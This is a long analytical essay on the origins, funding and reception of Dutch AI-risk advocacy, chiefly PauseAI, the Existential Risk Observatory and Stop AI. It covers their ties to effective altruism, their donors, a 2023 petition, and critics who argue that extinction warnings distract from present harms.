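Meindertsma said in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024) that for about seven years he had thought of AI safety as an abstract, interesting problem that somebody else would have to fix. GPT-3 and GPT-4 then convinced him that the problem could arise in his own lifetime. Around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, he cried every few days for roughly two months. He compares this to coming to terms with being diagnosed with a dangerous disease.

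His interest therefore began around 2016. Dutch rationalists and effective altruists already shared a meetup page, and EA Netherlands registered as a charity soon afterwards, so he could easily have met either group. But the sources he names are foreign. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, traces his preoccupation with AI to a talk by Nick Bostrom, which fits what *De Groene Amsterdammer* reported later that year.

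He also picked up some ideas and vocabulary from the rationalists. Van Heezik noticed how readily he used terms like "p-doom", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a comparison between people and ants. Road builders kill the ants in a hill under a planned road, even though they don't set out to. Meindertsma thinks a superintelligent AI would most likely destroy humanity in the same way, as a side effect of some other project.

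There is no evidence that Meindertsma belonged to an effective altruist or rationalist group before May 2023. He doesn't mention one in the podcast interview, though it covers his grief, the protests and his opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Van Heezik had good reason to look for a tie, since the feature is about the influence of effective altruist money. It connects Barten to an effective altruist platform but reports no such link for Meindertsma. However, neither interviewer seems to have asked him directly, and he may have gone to a meetup or read the forums for years without calling himself a member.

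His practical experience came from elsewhere. Before Ontola, he co-founded Argu, an open-source e-democracy platform for involving people in decision-making. This may explain why he responded to the danger by organising citizens, while most people who had read the same things became researchers or ran courses. He told Volpicelli that he wanted to get people into an "act" mode and have them contact their politicians. He had no background in protest, and later described the first demonstrators as "just a bunch of people who were concerned about AI".

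### Who came to the first protests

Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) says PauseAI's name was inspired by an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on training the largest AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Observatory, co-founded the institute, so the demand for a pause has roots in the same international circles. But thousands of people signed the letter and it was widely reported, so Meindertsma didn't need contacts in those circles to hear about it.

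He then made the demand stricter. PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers can build "provably safe" AI. By this he means they can guarantee mathematically, before release or even before training, that a system won't escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

For the first protest, PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The protesters asked governments, and the European Union in particular, to organise a summit on the risks of AI. Volpicelli counted five protesters, though Meindertsma later remembered seven. One was Ruben Dieleman, who worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, and another was a robotics student. Dieleman's presence is the earliest documented link between the two Dutch campaigns. It shows that they were in contact within weeks of PauseAI's start, but not whether the Observatory sent him or he went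 on his own initiative.

Meindertsma told Volpicelli that most members of PauseAI had a background in AI safety or worked in tech. A year later he said that many of the protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or other technical people, and that PauseAI was trying to become more diverse. In 2023, someone with a background in AI safety had very likely come across effective altruism or LessWrong, because people in those movements ran many of the field's courses and forums. A software engineer might just have tried GPT-4 at work and been alarmed by it. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many came from AI safety and how many from ordinary tech jobs.

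The Discord group had about 140 members the day after the Brussels protest. Khatsenkova's *Could AI lead us to extinction?* reported that PauseAI had nearly 300 members in June, and by April 2024 the server had about 800. The Dutch student groups had counted 162 course graduates by late 2023, and PauseAI was already holding protests in Britain, Germany, Denmark and the United States. Most of the new members must therefore have come from outside the Dutch groups.

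Few of PauseAI's supporters protested, and by April 2024 its largest demonstration had attracted perhaps 20 people. Others designed posters, made videos, wrote to their representatives or worked on policy proposals. Meindertsma later received $85,500 for volunteer stipends on the funding site Manifund and thanked a donor called Greg Colbourn.

### Working with the Observatory

In July 2023, two months after the Brussels protest, Barten and Meindertsma published their joint article in *TIME*. Most of its argument would have been familiar to readers of LessWrong. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that AI is more likely to cause human extinction than climate change, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war combined. They then describe an intelligence explosion, in which an AI as capable as people could do AI research and build a better AI, which could build a better one still, with no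 known limit.

The policy is more specific than PauseAI's slogans. Governments would prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. They would judge this by the computation used, and adjust the limit as developers learned to achieve the same capability with less. Britain and the United States could start at once, because the leading companies were based there. Other countries would join through a treaty, which Barten and Meindertsma hoped governments would sign at the British AI summit that autumn. The summit produced no such treaty, and AI companies have since trained models far more capable than GPT-4.

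When the article appeared on the EA Forum, one reader congratulated "Otto and Joep". A commenter called it a reasonable summary of the case for a pause that relied a bit too heavily on the idea of a "god-like AI". The article's comparison with Magnus Carlsen, the chess grandmaster who beats ordinary players with moves they can't predict, also drew an objection. The objector argued that the more intelligent side can still lose if it starts from a weak enough position. They said they could easily beat the best chess program if it started without its queen, and that an angry bear would beat them in a cage despite their PhD. Someone else replied that an AI would also have far more knowledge and speed. The exchange shows that some effective altruists doubted the argument for a pause itself, not only the wisdom of campaigning for one.

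The Existential Risk Observatory also hosted an evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a centre for public debate in Amsterdam, where Meindertsma was to talk about trying to prevent AI disasters and suggest how to "channel your worries" and become an activist too. Of all the events that Dutch groups held on AI risk, this one came closest to recruiting for protest. Some of the audience may have had no connection to either movement, since anyone could sign up and the newspaper *NRC* had written about Meindertsma and other activists the month before.

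PauseAI also took part in the national coordination forum from autumn 2023, and Barten later joined its board. All of these links date from after PauseAI was founded. They show two campaigns helping each other, mainly through Barten, rather than effective altruists setting up a protest group.

### A Dutch chapter with German help

PauseAI became an international organisation long before it had a proper Dutch branch. In early 2026, it listed chapter leaders in a dozen countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Serbia, but none for the Netherlands. All three members of its global board were from the Netherlands, while its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was French.

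Around 25 people protested in Amsterdam on 13 December 2025, according to PauseAI (2025). Their demand made particular sense in the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories need for the most advanced AI chips. The protesters wanted the government to require ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept inspections by an independent commission and impose the same conditions on their own business customers. They pointed out that ASML already restricts exports to China and Russia.

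In the same month, 517 people attended EA Netherlands' conference in Amsterdam, about 20 times as many as joined the protest. Many of them worked on other causes, but the gap suggests that few Dutch effective altruists who worried about AI were willing to demonstrate about it. Someone from abroad may even have organised the protest. An undated PauseAI listing for a protest in Amsterdam, possibly the same one, names Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany as the host.

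The Dutch chapter then tried to organise itself, using EA Netherlands' office. PauseAI invited its members, the effective altruism community and anyone else interested in AI safety to a *2026 Kickstart* there. The plan was a short presentation by Meindertsma, then half an hour on goals for 2026 and half an hour on next steps. Eleven people registered. PauseAI NL also announced a "foundational event" at the office, with a session on how to pitch to different audiences, advice from Schmidt on talking to politicians and a presentation by Raphaël Weuts on European AI law. Eight people registered. Attendance may have differed from registration, but both numbers are small for a chapter in the country where PauseAI began.

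The office is the clearest example of concrete help from EA Netherlands, and it came nearly three years after PauseAI was founded. Providing it doesn't mean that EA Netherlands endorses a pause, since people working on many causes use the same rooms. As of late 2026, the chapter has little public activity and doesn't seem to have announced an event since the founding meeting.

### Remmelt Ellen and Stop AI

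Remmelt Ellen went further than either Barten or Meindertsma. After co-founding EA Netherlands and helping with RAISE, he co-organised AI Safety Camp, a field-building programme in which newcomers work in teams on research projects. But he came to believe that nobody could indefinitely control an AI more capable than people. If so, further research can't make it safe, and the only solution is not to build it.

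By October 2024 he was an organiser of Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area that blocks the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025), by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes him as saying that his co-organisers were willing to be arrested repeatedly. In February 2025, police arrested three protesters who had barricaded OpenAI's doors. Four members went on trial that October.

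Ellen is the only documented link between Stop AI and the Dutch groups. Stop AI's two central organisers were Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller who had already protested about climate change and abortion rights, and Sam Kirchner, who had worked as an electrical technician and a delivery driver. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the group's approach resembles that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British climate movements. Barten had been active in Extinction Rebellion, so climate activism influenced people in both countries before they campaigned on AI.

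Stop AI doesn't seem to owe effective altruist donors much either. Weiss-Blatt, a harsh critic of the whole AI-risk movement who often stresses its wealthy backers, describes Stop AI as a loose group of volunteers without such funding. The group's relations with the rationalists are poor, and its Twitter account called Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer".

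In November 2025, Stop AI expelled Kirchner. It said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group warned the police and the AI companies that he might be dangerous, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Ellen reported that Kirchner had left his phone and laptop behind, and wrote, "I hope he's alive". Nothing suggests that Ellen supported violence, and Stop AI acted against its co-founder within days. But episodes like this made other people in AI safety nervous about protest.

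### Why effective altruists disagree about protest

People in AI safety have traditionally worked with AI companies, research centres and think tanks, and UnHerd notes that wanting to be taken seriously made them cautious about campaigning. This caution is easy to defend on effective altruist grounds. Experts may need years to win a ministry's trust, and an official who associates AI risk with doomsday slogans may not listen to a careful briefing. A bad protest can therefore harm people who had no say in it. The Centre for Effective Altruism had a similar worry when it refused to fund EA Netherlands in 2017.

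Alarming forecasts can also reduce trust in campaigners. In June 2023, Meindertsma told Khatsenkova that there was "a real chance" someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months. Nobody did, and although he hadn't said it would happen, a journalist who remembered the remark might reasonably take his next warning less seriously.

Violence could do much more damage. The suspect in an April 2026 attack on Sam Altman had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. Fortune reports that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. An open chat group can attract thousands of volunteers with few resources, but its organisers can't vet everyone who joins, and outsiders may not care whether someone was a member or just a user. However, anyone who believes that AI companies may kill everyone could turn violent without joining a campaign.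 It's hard to say whether a peaceful movement makes violence more likely, or less likely by giving frightened people something better to do.

Supporters of protest can appeal to effective altruist principles too. If nearly everyone with money and expertise works on the inside, campaigning is neglected, and an extra campaigner may achieve more than an extra researcher. Barten says politicians often tell him in private that they agree but don't dare to act. If so, inside work is also limited, because a better policy paper won't help them with their voters.

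*Go Mobilize*, an EA Forum study of the protests against genetically modified crops, found that small demonstrations can win far more coverage than their numbers would suggest, and that AI protests had already done so. The Brussels protest of five people, for example, got a long article in *Politico*. The study also found that a few trigger events had rapidly changed public opinion about modified crops and were crucial to Europe's turn towards stricter rules. This gives campaigners a reason to organise early even if most protests achieve nothing, because they can't build a movement in the week after an AI disaster. But *Go Mobilize* described a lack of political allies as the main obstacle for AI protesters, and left open whether any policymaker supported a pause.

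PauseAI has gained a little political support, at least in Britain. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the main organiser says that a year earlier the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people and no prominent politician was associated with PauseAI. Since then, on about £100,000 a year, the group had written an open letter that 63 British politicians signed, held two conferences and arranged another in the European Parliament. The organiser was writing for possible donors when the group's money was about to run out. Signing a letter also commits a politician to much less than voting for a pause, but 63 signatures are still a considerable result for such a small budget.

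*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that some of the strongest government responses to climate change came in the last few years, largely because of civil disobedience by groups such as Extinction Rebellion. The timing fits, but in those years renewable energy also became much cheaper and extreme weather made climate change harder to ignore. The post warns that one movement can't simply copy another's tactics. Extinction Rebellion could also cite decades of climate science, whereas experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

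Some of the disagreement is about the demand rather than the tactic. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, asked Meindertsma how anyone would know when to end the pause. Meindertsma admitted that this was vague and that he wasn't convinced anyone could build a provably safe AI. He argued that governments can end a pause whenever they like, but nobody can undo creating a superintelligence. Greenberg also raised the concern that reckless developers would catch up if careful ones stopped. Meindertsma replied that governments could prevent this by tracking chips, because almost all the advanced ones come from a single Taiwanese manufacturer that depends on ASML's machines. This is a serious answer, but it only works if the governments concerned cooperate, which depends on whether protesters can persuade them.

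The case for protest as a way to get attention has weakened since 2023. Meindertsma said in 2024 that journalists had covered the first protests well but later ones hardly at all, because the story was no longer new. PauseAI therefore began to concentrate on recruiting and training volunteers. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee's account, describes a gathering in the United States where supporters protested and met congressional staff. That protest also got limited outside attention, but it strengthened the group's solidarity. The meetings were hard to evaluate but seemed to go well, especially when someone with technical knowledge went with someone who knew about policy. If this is typical, protests are now useful mainly for keeping volunteers together between rounds of lobbying, which is much closer to the work cautious effective altruists have always preferred.

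## Who paid for the networks and the campaigns?

A five-person protest outside an office costs little more than train tickets, while the conference that EA Netherlands held in Amsterdam in December 2025 cost about €181,000. Some press critics say wealthy donors are behind the whole movement against AI risk. If that is true in the Netherlands, the campaigners should have received money before they began. The opposite claim is that Barten and Meindertsma managed without donors. The dates and amounts of the known grants allow a rough check of both claims.

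### EA Netherlands and its office

EA Netherlands spent about €197,000 on its operations in its latest grant period. In 2018, after CEA refused them a grant, the founders budgeted €6,900 for a year's overheads. CEA's programmes now provide most of its funding.

Employing the two co-directors, each for four days a week, cost €135,000. Evaluation, including the 24 interviews, cost €20,000, and marketing cost €18,000. Support for the roughly 16 local groups cost about €5,000, mostly for an annual retreat. The office cost €6,000, which left about €13,000 for events and running costs, so the three AI safety co-working days can't have cost much.

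CEA paid for the conference with a separate events grant, two-thirds of which went on the venue. EA Netherlands puts the cost at €387 per attendee, down from €586 in 2024. But €181,000 divided by 517 attendees is €350, so the €387 and €350 figures must be based on different totals or head counts.

EA Netherlands' €6,000 covered half the cost of the office, and the rest came from co-tenants and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to build the movement. At that price, the two evenings PauseAI's Dutch chapter planned there were worth less than €100. There is no record of any other financial help from EA Netherlands to PauseAI.

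In the September 2025 survey, 17 of 24 office users had received money from funders close to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The office had at most 39 different visitors a month, so even if nobody outside the survey had received such money, the share of monthly visitors who had would be over 40 per cent. The survey doesn't show how much they received or how many of them worked on AI.

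Dutch effective altruists also give away their own money. At one large Dutch technology company, a workplace group led hundreds of colleagues to donate over $850,000 to charities in three years. That is more than PauseAI spent worldwide in its first three years. Some Dutch effective altruists may have given to PauseAI privately, but the community could have paid for a much larger campaign if enough of its members had wanted one.

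### The Observatory's first grant

The Existential Risk Observatory funded itself in 2021. Its first known grant came from Jaan Tallinn in the first half of 2022. The grant was reported as $44,000 for general support, meaning the Observatory could spend it as it liked. That amount matches the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list (2022).

The grant was small by Tallinn's standards. The Observatory received half a per cent of the roughly $8.6 million given across the 32 grants on the list. Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety research, got nearly 30 times as much. Five evaluators advised Tallinn, each estimating how much good more money would do at each organisation. The process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant doesn't mean that most of the five were keen on press work.

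The Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations (now the Center for Future Generations) also gave money. Barten describes the support from all three funders as relatively modest. The three were not fully independent of one another, since Tallinn had also given money to the Long-Term Future Fund.

Barten's prices give a rough idea of how much money the Observatory needed. In November 2024 he told possible donors that $35,000 would buy about two articles in leading media and ten smaller items. At that rate, the four *TIME* articles and 20 or so other items of the previous two years would have cost about $70,000. Four debates at $20,000 each would add $80,000, bringing the total to about $150,000, or $75,000 a year. These prices come from a fundraising appeal rather than accounts, so the real figure could be quite different. If they are about right, Tallinn's $44,000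 paid for more than half a year's work.

When Barten wrote the appeal, the Observatory had enough money for about five months. It was still launching projects in January 2026, so it must have raised more money or cut its costs.

### Stipends, small gifts and one large donor

PauseAI had no legal entity of its own until February 2024, so gifts to it weren't tax-deductible for most of its first year. In November 2024, PauseAI said on its donation page that it still couldn't afford to employ anyone full-time.

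An undated roadmap from about this period shows that PauseAI still had around €90,000 in the bank and had given volunteers more than €40,000 in "microgrants" for small projects. Almost everyone worked unpaid, so it could have carried on for a long time without new donations. Google also granted it $10,000 a month in advertising, but Google gives free advertising to many kinds of charities, so this was hardly an endorsement. PauseAI later held a large protest in London against Google's AI company, DeepMind.

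In 2024 PauseAI started raising money on Manifund to pay local organisers a stipend of €2,100 a year. It chose this amount because it was the most that a Dutch charity could pay a volunteer tax-free. Organisers who paid tax in other countries had to check the rules there.

The stipend was meant to cover eight hours of volunteering a week, or about €5 an hour, far below the Dutch minimum wage. In return, an organiser had to hold at least six events a year, three of them with a direct purpose such as protesting, handing out flyers or writing to politicians. The goal of €42,000 would pay 20 organisers for a year. In December 2025 PauseAI ran an appeal for €21,000, enough to pay ten people €175 a month for a year.

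PauseAI reported on Manifund that about 80 per cent of its money came from individuals, at least some of whom belonged to the networks. Greg Colbourn, who founded the EA Hotel where RAISE had worked, gave $90,000 around the end of 2024. Meindertsma received $85,500, which is 5 per cent less, so this was probably Colbourn's gift after Manifund's fee. The gift was about twice the original goal, and Colbourn let PauseAI spend the surplus on staff.

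Colbourn gave the same amount to PauseAI US, a separate organisation, and urged other people with at least a million to do the same. He was disappointed that the big AI safety funders still focused overwhelmingly on technical work, which he didn't expect to succeed in time. Another donor, Michael Dickens, thought it was too early to tell whether PauseAI was doing a good job, but considered it a good bet because public advocacy was more neglected than alignment research, a typical effective altruist argument. Remmelt Ellen, the co-founder of EA Netherlands, wrote that he trusted Meindertsma.

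### A grant from the Future of Life Institute

PauseAI received its first large institutional grant in 2025, from the Future of Life Institute. It announced the grant that September in *A new phase for PauseAI* and advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. By then, it had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

PauseAI did not announce how much the Future of Life Institute gave it. The institute took in $45.2 million in contributions in 2025, so it could afford the donation. It also gave $200,000 to the separate American organisation, according to the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), but that money doesn't count towards the Dutch foundation's total.

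In June 2026 PauseAI Global, the international organisation behind the Dutch foundation, said its total budget since 2023 was under $600,000. Much of this was spent outside the Netherlands. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, reports that PauseAI Global had paid all the British chapter's costs, most recently about £100,000 a year, but could do so only until the end of June.

PauseAI Global's money was due to run out in October. It asked for $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two conferences annually. With $1 million it would also hire organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, so that it would be "never again one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million it would run its first paid campaigns and give chapters about ten times as much support. The new staff had made PauseAI more professional, but also much more dependent on donors than when almost everyone was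 a volunteer.

Possible donors gave several reasons for hesitating in the comments on da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), the LessWrong version of the appeal:

- One called PauseAI's strategy close to the best available, but hadn't donated because it didn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, and admitted that he had no evidence for the number.
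- Another had marched in London in February 2026 and was troubled that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.
- A third refused to give while PauseAI shared its name with PauseAI US, whose leader had attacked him personally online.

In reply to the first objection, an Australian commenter said that every country has some influence on others. This is true but doesn't show that a donor should prefer PauseAI to a group that lobbies in Washington. According to PauseAI, ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies there, had about ten times PauseAI's budget.

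PauseAI does not seem to have announced what happened in October. On 25 November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) described grassroots groups in general as still very underfunded. Most of the groups in this overview wrote their own entries and had an obvious interest in saying they were underfunded.

Some chapters could probably survive without the central staff. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff. PauseAI Australia had received no grants, and its seven regular volunteers together worked about 40 hours a week. The Dutch chapter is smaller and has had no visible staff.

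### Which came first?

The table shows the main sums for the three organisations:

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Netherlands | Mainly CEA | about €197,000 (total spending) | Latest grant period | Staff, courses, evaluation, office |
| EA Netherlands | CEA | about €181,000 | 2025 | Amsterdam conference |
| Observatory | Its own founders | Unknown | 2021 | Starting up |
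| Observatory | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $44,000 | 2022 | General support |
| Observatory | Long-Term Future Fund | "Modest" | By 2024 | Unknown |
| Observatory | International Center for Future Generations | "Modest" | By 2024 | Unknown |
| PauseAI | Greg Colbourn | $90,000 before fees | Around the end of 2024 | Stipends and staff |
| PauseAI | Future of Life Institute | Unknown | 2025 | Expansion, including four paid jobs |
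| PauseAI | All donors together | under $600,000 | 2023 to mid-2026 | All work worldwide |

Both Dutch campaigns were active before these rich donors funded them, which counts against the claim that such donors created Dutch advocacy. The Observatory had already held a conference and placed two newspaper articles when it received Tallinn's grant. PauseAI had been protesting for about a year and a half before Colbourn's gift, and for more than two years before it announced the institute's grant. Neither campaign names Coefficient Giving, the richest of the funders around the Dutch networks, among its main backers.

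Nothing suggests that a donor privately promised money before a campaign started, though one could have. The hope of a grant could also have encouraged a founder such as Barten, who was preparing an application to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020 and so knew that institutions might pay for work on existential risk. But he and Meindertsma both had companies, which probably made it easier to start without a grant.

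The campaigns did need some donor money. The Observatory probably could not have kept paying $20,000 for a debate from its founders' own money, and PauseAI needed large gifts to employ people. Donors had also supported the development of some of the campaigners' ideas long before they funded the campaigners themselves. They helped to fund the Oxford institute whose researcher Barten heard in London, and the Future of Life Institute published the letter that inspired PauseAI's name.

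There is little sign that the institute's money influenced PauseAI's campaign, for instance by making it more cautious. In the newsletter that announced the money, PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its demand for a pause because some readers thought it implied a short pause. This took PauseAI further from the six months that the institute's own letter had asked for in 2023. More likely, the institute chose a campaign whose aims it already liked.

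PauseAI's accounts could show who else donated and how much. Its first annual report was due by the end of June 2026, but PauseAI's legal page still lists it as forthcoming. The report would also not cover the nine months before the foundation existed, when an early donor would have mattered most.

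## Why did other Dutch technology groups keep their distance?

Dutch people were campaigning about digital technology long before the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI existed. Bits of Freedom defends privacy and free speech online. Waag Futurelab, a research institute in Amsterdam, wants public values to guide the design of technology. Both had contacts in politics and the press that the two new organisations could have used. In June 2023, a month after PauseAI's first protest, Joep Meindertsma helped to launch a petition on AI that seemed broad enough for Bits of Freedom and Waag to sign, but both refused.

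### A petition for a wide public

The petition was called "Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"). Its public faces were Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament for the liberal party D66, and Mark Thiessen, a former campaign strategist for the VVD, then the prime minister's party. They presented it to parliament on 13 June and defended it in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Dommering (2023), an emeritus professor of information law, writes that just under 600 "well-known" Dutch people signed at once. The essayist Bas Heijne and the journalist Sander Schimmelpenninck were among them.

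Meindertsma was also one of the initiators, and his first draft put more weight on extinction. He told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed that version, so the initiators kept existential risk in the text but put most of the emphasis on bias, disinformation and privacy. Van Heezik calls the result a kind of Dutch compromise.

Verhoeven and Thiessen argued mainly from the history of the internet. According to Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI*, they wrote that policymakers would have done far more about market power, privacy violations and disinformation if they had known in the early years what they know now. People could support their demands without believing that AI might kill anyone. The initiators wanted European rules for AI before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. Every ministry would have to work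 out where AI would fundamentally affect its field. They also asked for more research into the risks and a rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI.

Dommering thinks people raise the alarm at every new use of AI, and he attributes this partly to a superstition that a robot will take over from thinking humans. Yet he also concluded that the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, would give people only very limited protection.

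The government replied within four weeks. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter from the interior ministry, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen wrote that the initiators wanted politicians to take control and that "we are doing that too". She pointed to the AI Act and to a treaty under negotiation at the Council of Europe. She promised to look into how authorities could always disclose that a decision rests on an algorithm. She also said the government was already investing heavily in AI safety research, and gave the example of an €87 million programme led by the University of Amsterdam with 51 partners.

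That programme is mainly about making AI reliable and explainable, which is quite different from what Meindertsma means by safety. The official response doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. The softer text had won the campaigners hundreds of signatures and a quick response, but it also let the government respond without discussing the danger that had led Meindertsma to start PauseAI.

### Two refusals without a public explanation

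Van Heezik attributes the refusals to an "allergy" to existential risk among organisations that work on technology and human rights. This is a journalist's interpretation, and neither Waag nor Bits of Freedom seems to have explained its decision in public.

Their other statements make the interpretation plausible, at least for Waag. Six weeks after the petition, an interviewer asked Waag's director, Marleen Stikker, whether people should worry that AI will soon lead a life of its own. "Nonsense," she replied in HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023). Stikker (2023), in *AI en Big Tech*, had argued that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that people are responsible for steering it. On this view, the important question is who builds AI systems and for what purpose, and talk of machines escaping everyone's control may understate those people's responsibility.

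Dutch activists also had a recent reason to care about systems already in use. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and one of its risk-scoring systems took nationality into account. Some families lost their homes. An organisation that had spent years on such cases might well resent a petition that seemed to use discrimination as respectable cover for a different worry.

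In August 2023, Bits of Freedom, Waag, Amnesty International and two other organisations sent political parties their joint demands for the coming election. The part on AI in Amnesty International's *Input verkiezingsprogrammas* (2023) begins with the many incidents in which algorithms discriminate or violate other human rights, then discusses how authorities check such systems. The groups also wanted a ban on facial recognition in public places. By November, this kind of work had led to a signed agreement, Waag's *Het digitale stembusakkoord 2023* (2023), whose signatories promised to work for public spaces free of biometric surveillance and for a minister of digital affairs.

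So a general reluctance to sign joint texts can't explain the refusals. But the petition was vaguer than these demands, and one of its public faces had worked for the largest party in the government these groups often criticised. Either could have been enough to keep them away, even without the passage on existential risk.

Academics were more divided. The Future of Life Institute's open letter for a pause had several Dutch supporters, including Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology in Delft, and Christoph Weniger of the University of Amsterdam, according to Computable. In Eindhoven, Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan backed a pause, in Cursor's *AI has the potential to save humanity*. These supporters may not all have feared extinction, since the letter also warned about propaganda and falsehoods, but their support shows that a Dutch expert on technology could work with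 people who did.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft who once lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, made the fullest Dutch case against the movement in van Heezik's feature in November 2023. He argued that the story about existential risk draws attention away from existing risks, and that technology companies find it useful because they would rather discuss possible future problems than accept regulation now.

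Meindertsma replied that people who worry about extinction also pay close attention to other dangers. Otto Barten had answered the same objection when he started the Observatory, but Van Heezik doesn't quote him.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support them, and so do events in the Dutch parliament. Within days of the call for a pause, Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP who had helped to expose the benefits scandal, submitted *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Leijten, 2023). She asked whether society and politicians, rather than technology companies, should decide the questions that AI raises. The government's answers (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023) dealt with bias, transparency and human oversight. A warning from technologists, many of whom feared losing control of AI, had led to a discussion of the issues Dobbe cares about.

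The government had also been slow to deal with present harms before extinction became a political topic. In 2021 it published guidance on preventing discrimination by algorithms. Two years later, 73 per cent of departments knew of the guidance, but only 8 per cent had used it, and then only once or in part. A public register of government algorithms opened in December 2022 with 109 entries and had 123 by the end of the following June. PauseAI was only a few weeks old by then, so it is hard to attribute the slow progress to its campaign.

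Dobbe's claim fits Britain better. In a speech before his AI summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted a statement on extinction and promised not to rush into regulation. Trade unions and human rights organisations complained that he had not invited the communities and workers most affected by AI. Experiments on newspaper readers can't rule out this kind of distraction, because seats at a summit and a minister's time are limited.

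### Do the warnings suit technology companies?

Sunak's summit also supports Dobbe's suspicion about motives. Research into distant dangers costs companies less than rules about their current products. Van Heezik cites a *TIME* investigation that found OpenAI had lobbied to keep ChatGPT out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to politicians about the dangers of AI.

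But companies can also benefit from reassuring people. In *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Bakker argues that fear of a super-robot blinds people to real dependencies. He notes that even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks superintelligence is far away. But Zuckerberg was selling AI too, and had at least as much reason to reassure people as Altman had to alarm them. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction only asked the world to treat the risk as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but Bakker describes it as a call to stop AI development now.

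Dobbe's argument doesn't fit the Dutch campaigners' demands very well. The limit Barten and Meindertsma had proposed in *TIME* would have stopped OpenAI's main business from growing. Talk of extinction also didn't prevent regulation in Europe. Just over a week after Dobbe's interview, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman while van Heezik was working on the story. Meindertsma saw this as proof that there was no conspiracy, and that scientists who feared AI were fighting people who wanted to make money from it. Dobbe partly agreed. He had little sympathy for the safety ideas of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, but thought Sutskever and some effective altruists on the board had resisted Altman's commercial course. Altman returned within five days. The people at OpenAI who worried about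 AI were probably sincere, but they had little power over the company.

### Did donors create the interest?

Dobbe thinks opportunism is the main reason existential risk gets attention. He said donors put millions into think tanks and lure students at top universities with prizes and scholarships. Van Heezik adds that Coefficient Giving had set aside nearly half a billion to recruit talent, and that students could get fellowships of $80,000 a year. Müller and Spielkamp put the same grantmaker's spending on AI safety research at $336 million in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the German and Swiss organisation AlgorithmWatch.

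This funder paid for Jelle Donders's community building, which is the clearest Dutch example. But both Dutch campaigns started before large donors supported them, and research on trustworthy AI wasn't short of money by comparison. The Amsterdam programme that Van Huffelen described has a budget well over a hundred times what PauseAI has spent worldwide since 2023.

Where donors did pay, the funding helps explain why some people can spend all week making the argument about AI risk, while a volunteer who helps victims of a faulty algorithm can work only in the evenings. The funding doesn't show whether the argument is true.

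### Is there any evidence for the danger?

Dobbe and other critics say there is no scientific evidence that AI will cause extinction. In some surveys, AI developers put the chance at 10 to 30 per cent, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. Meindertsma asked how much the lack of evidence matters when the stakes are so high. He thinks being able to imagine the scenarios is reason enough for research and precaution.

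That seems right for research, which costs little compared with the possible loss. But it isn't enough to justify a worldwide ban, because people can imagine many disasters and governments can't ban everything that might lead to one. To justify a pause, Meindertsma needs reasons to think this disaster is fairly likely.

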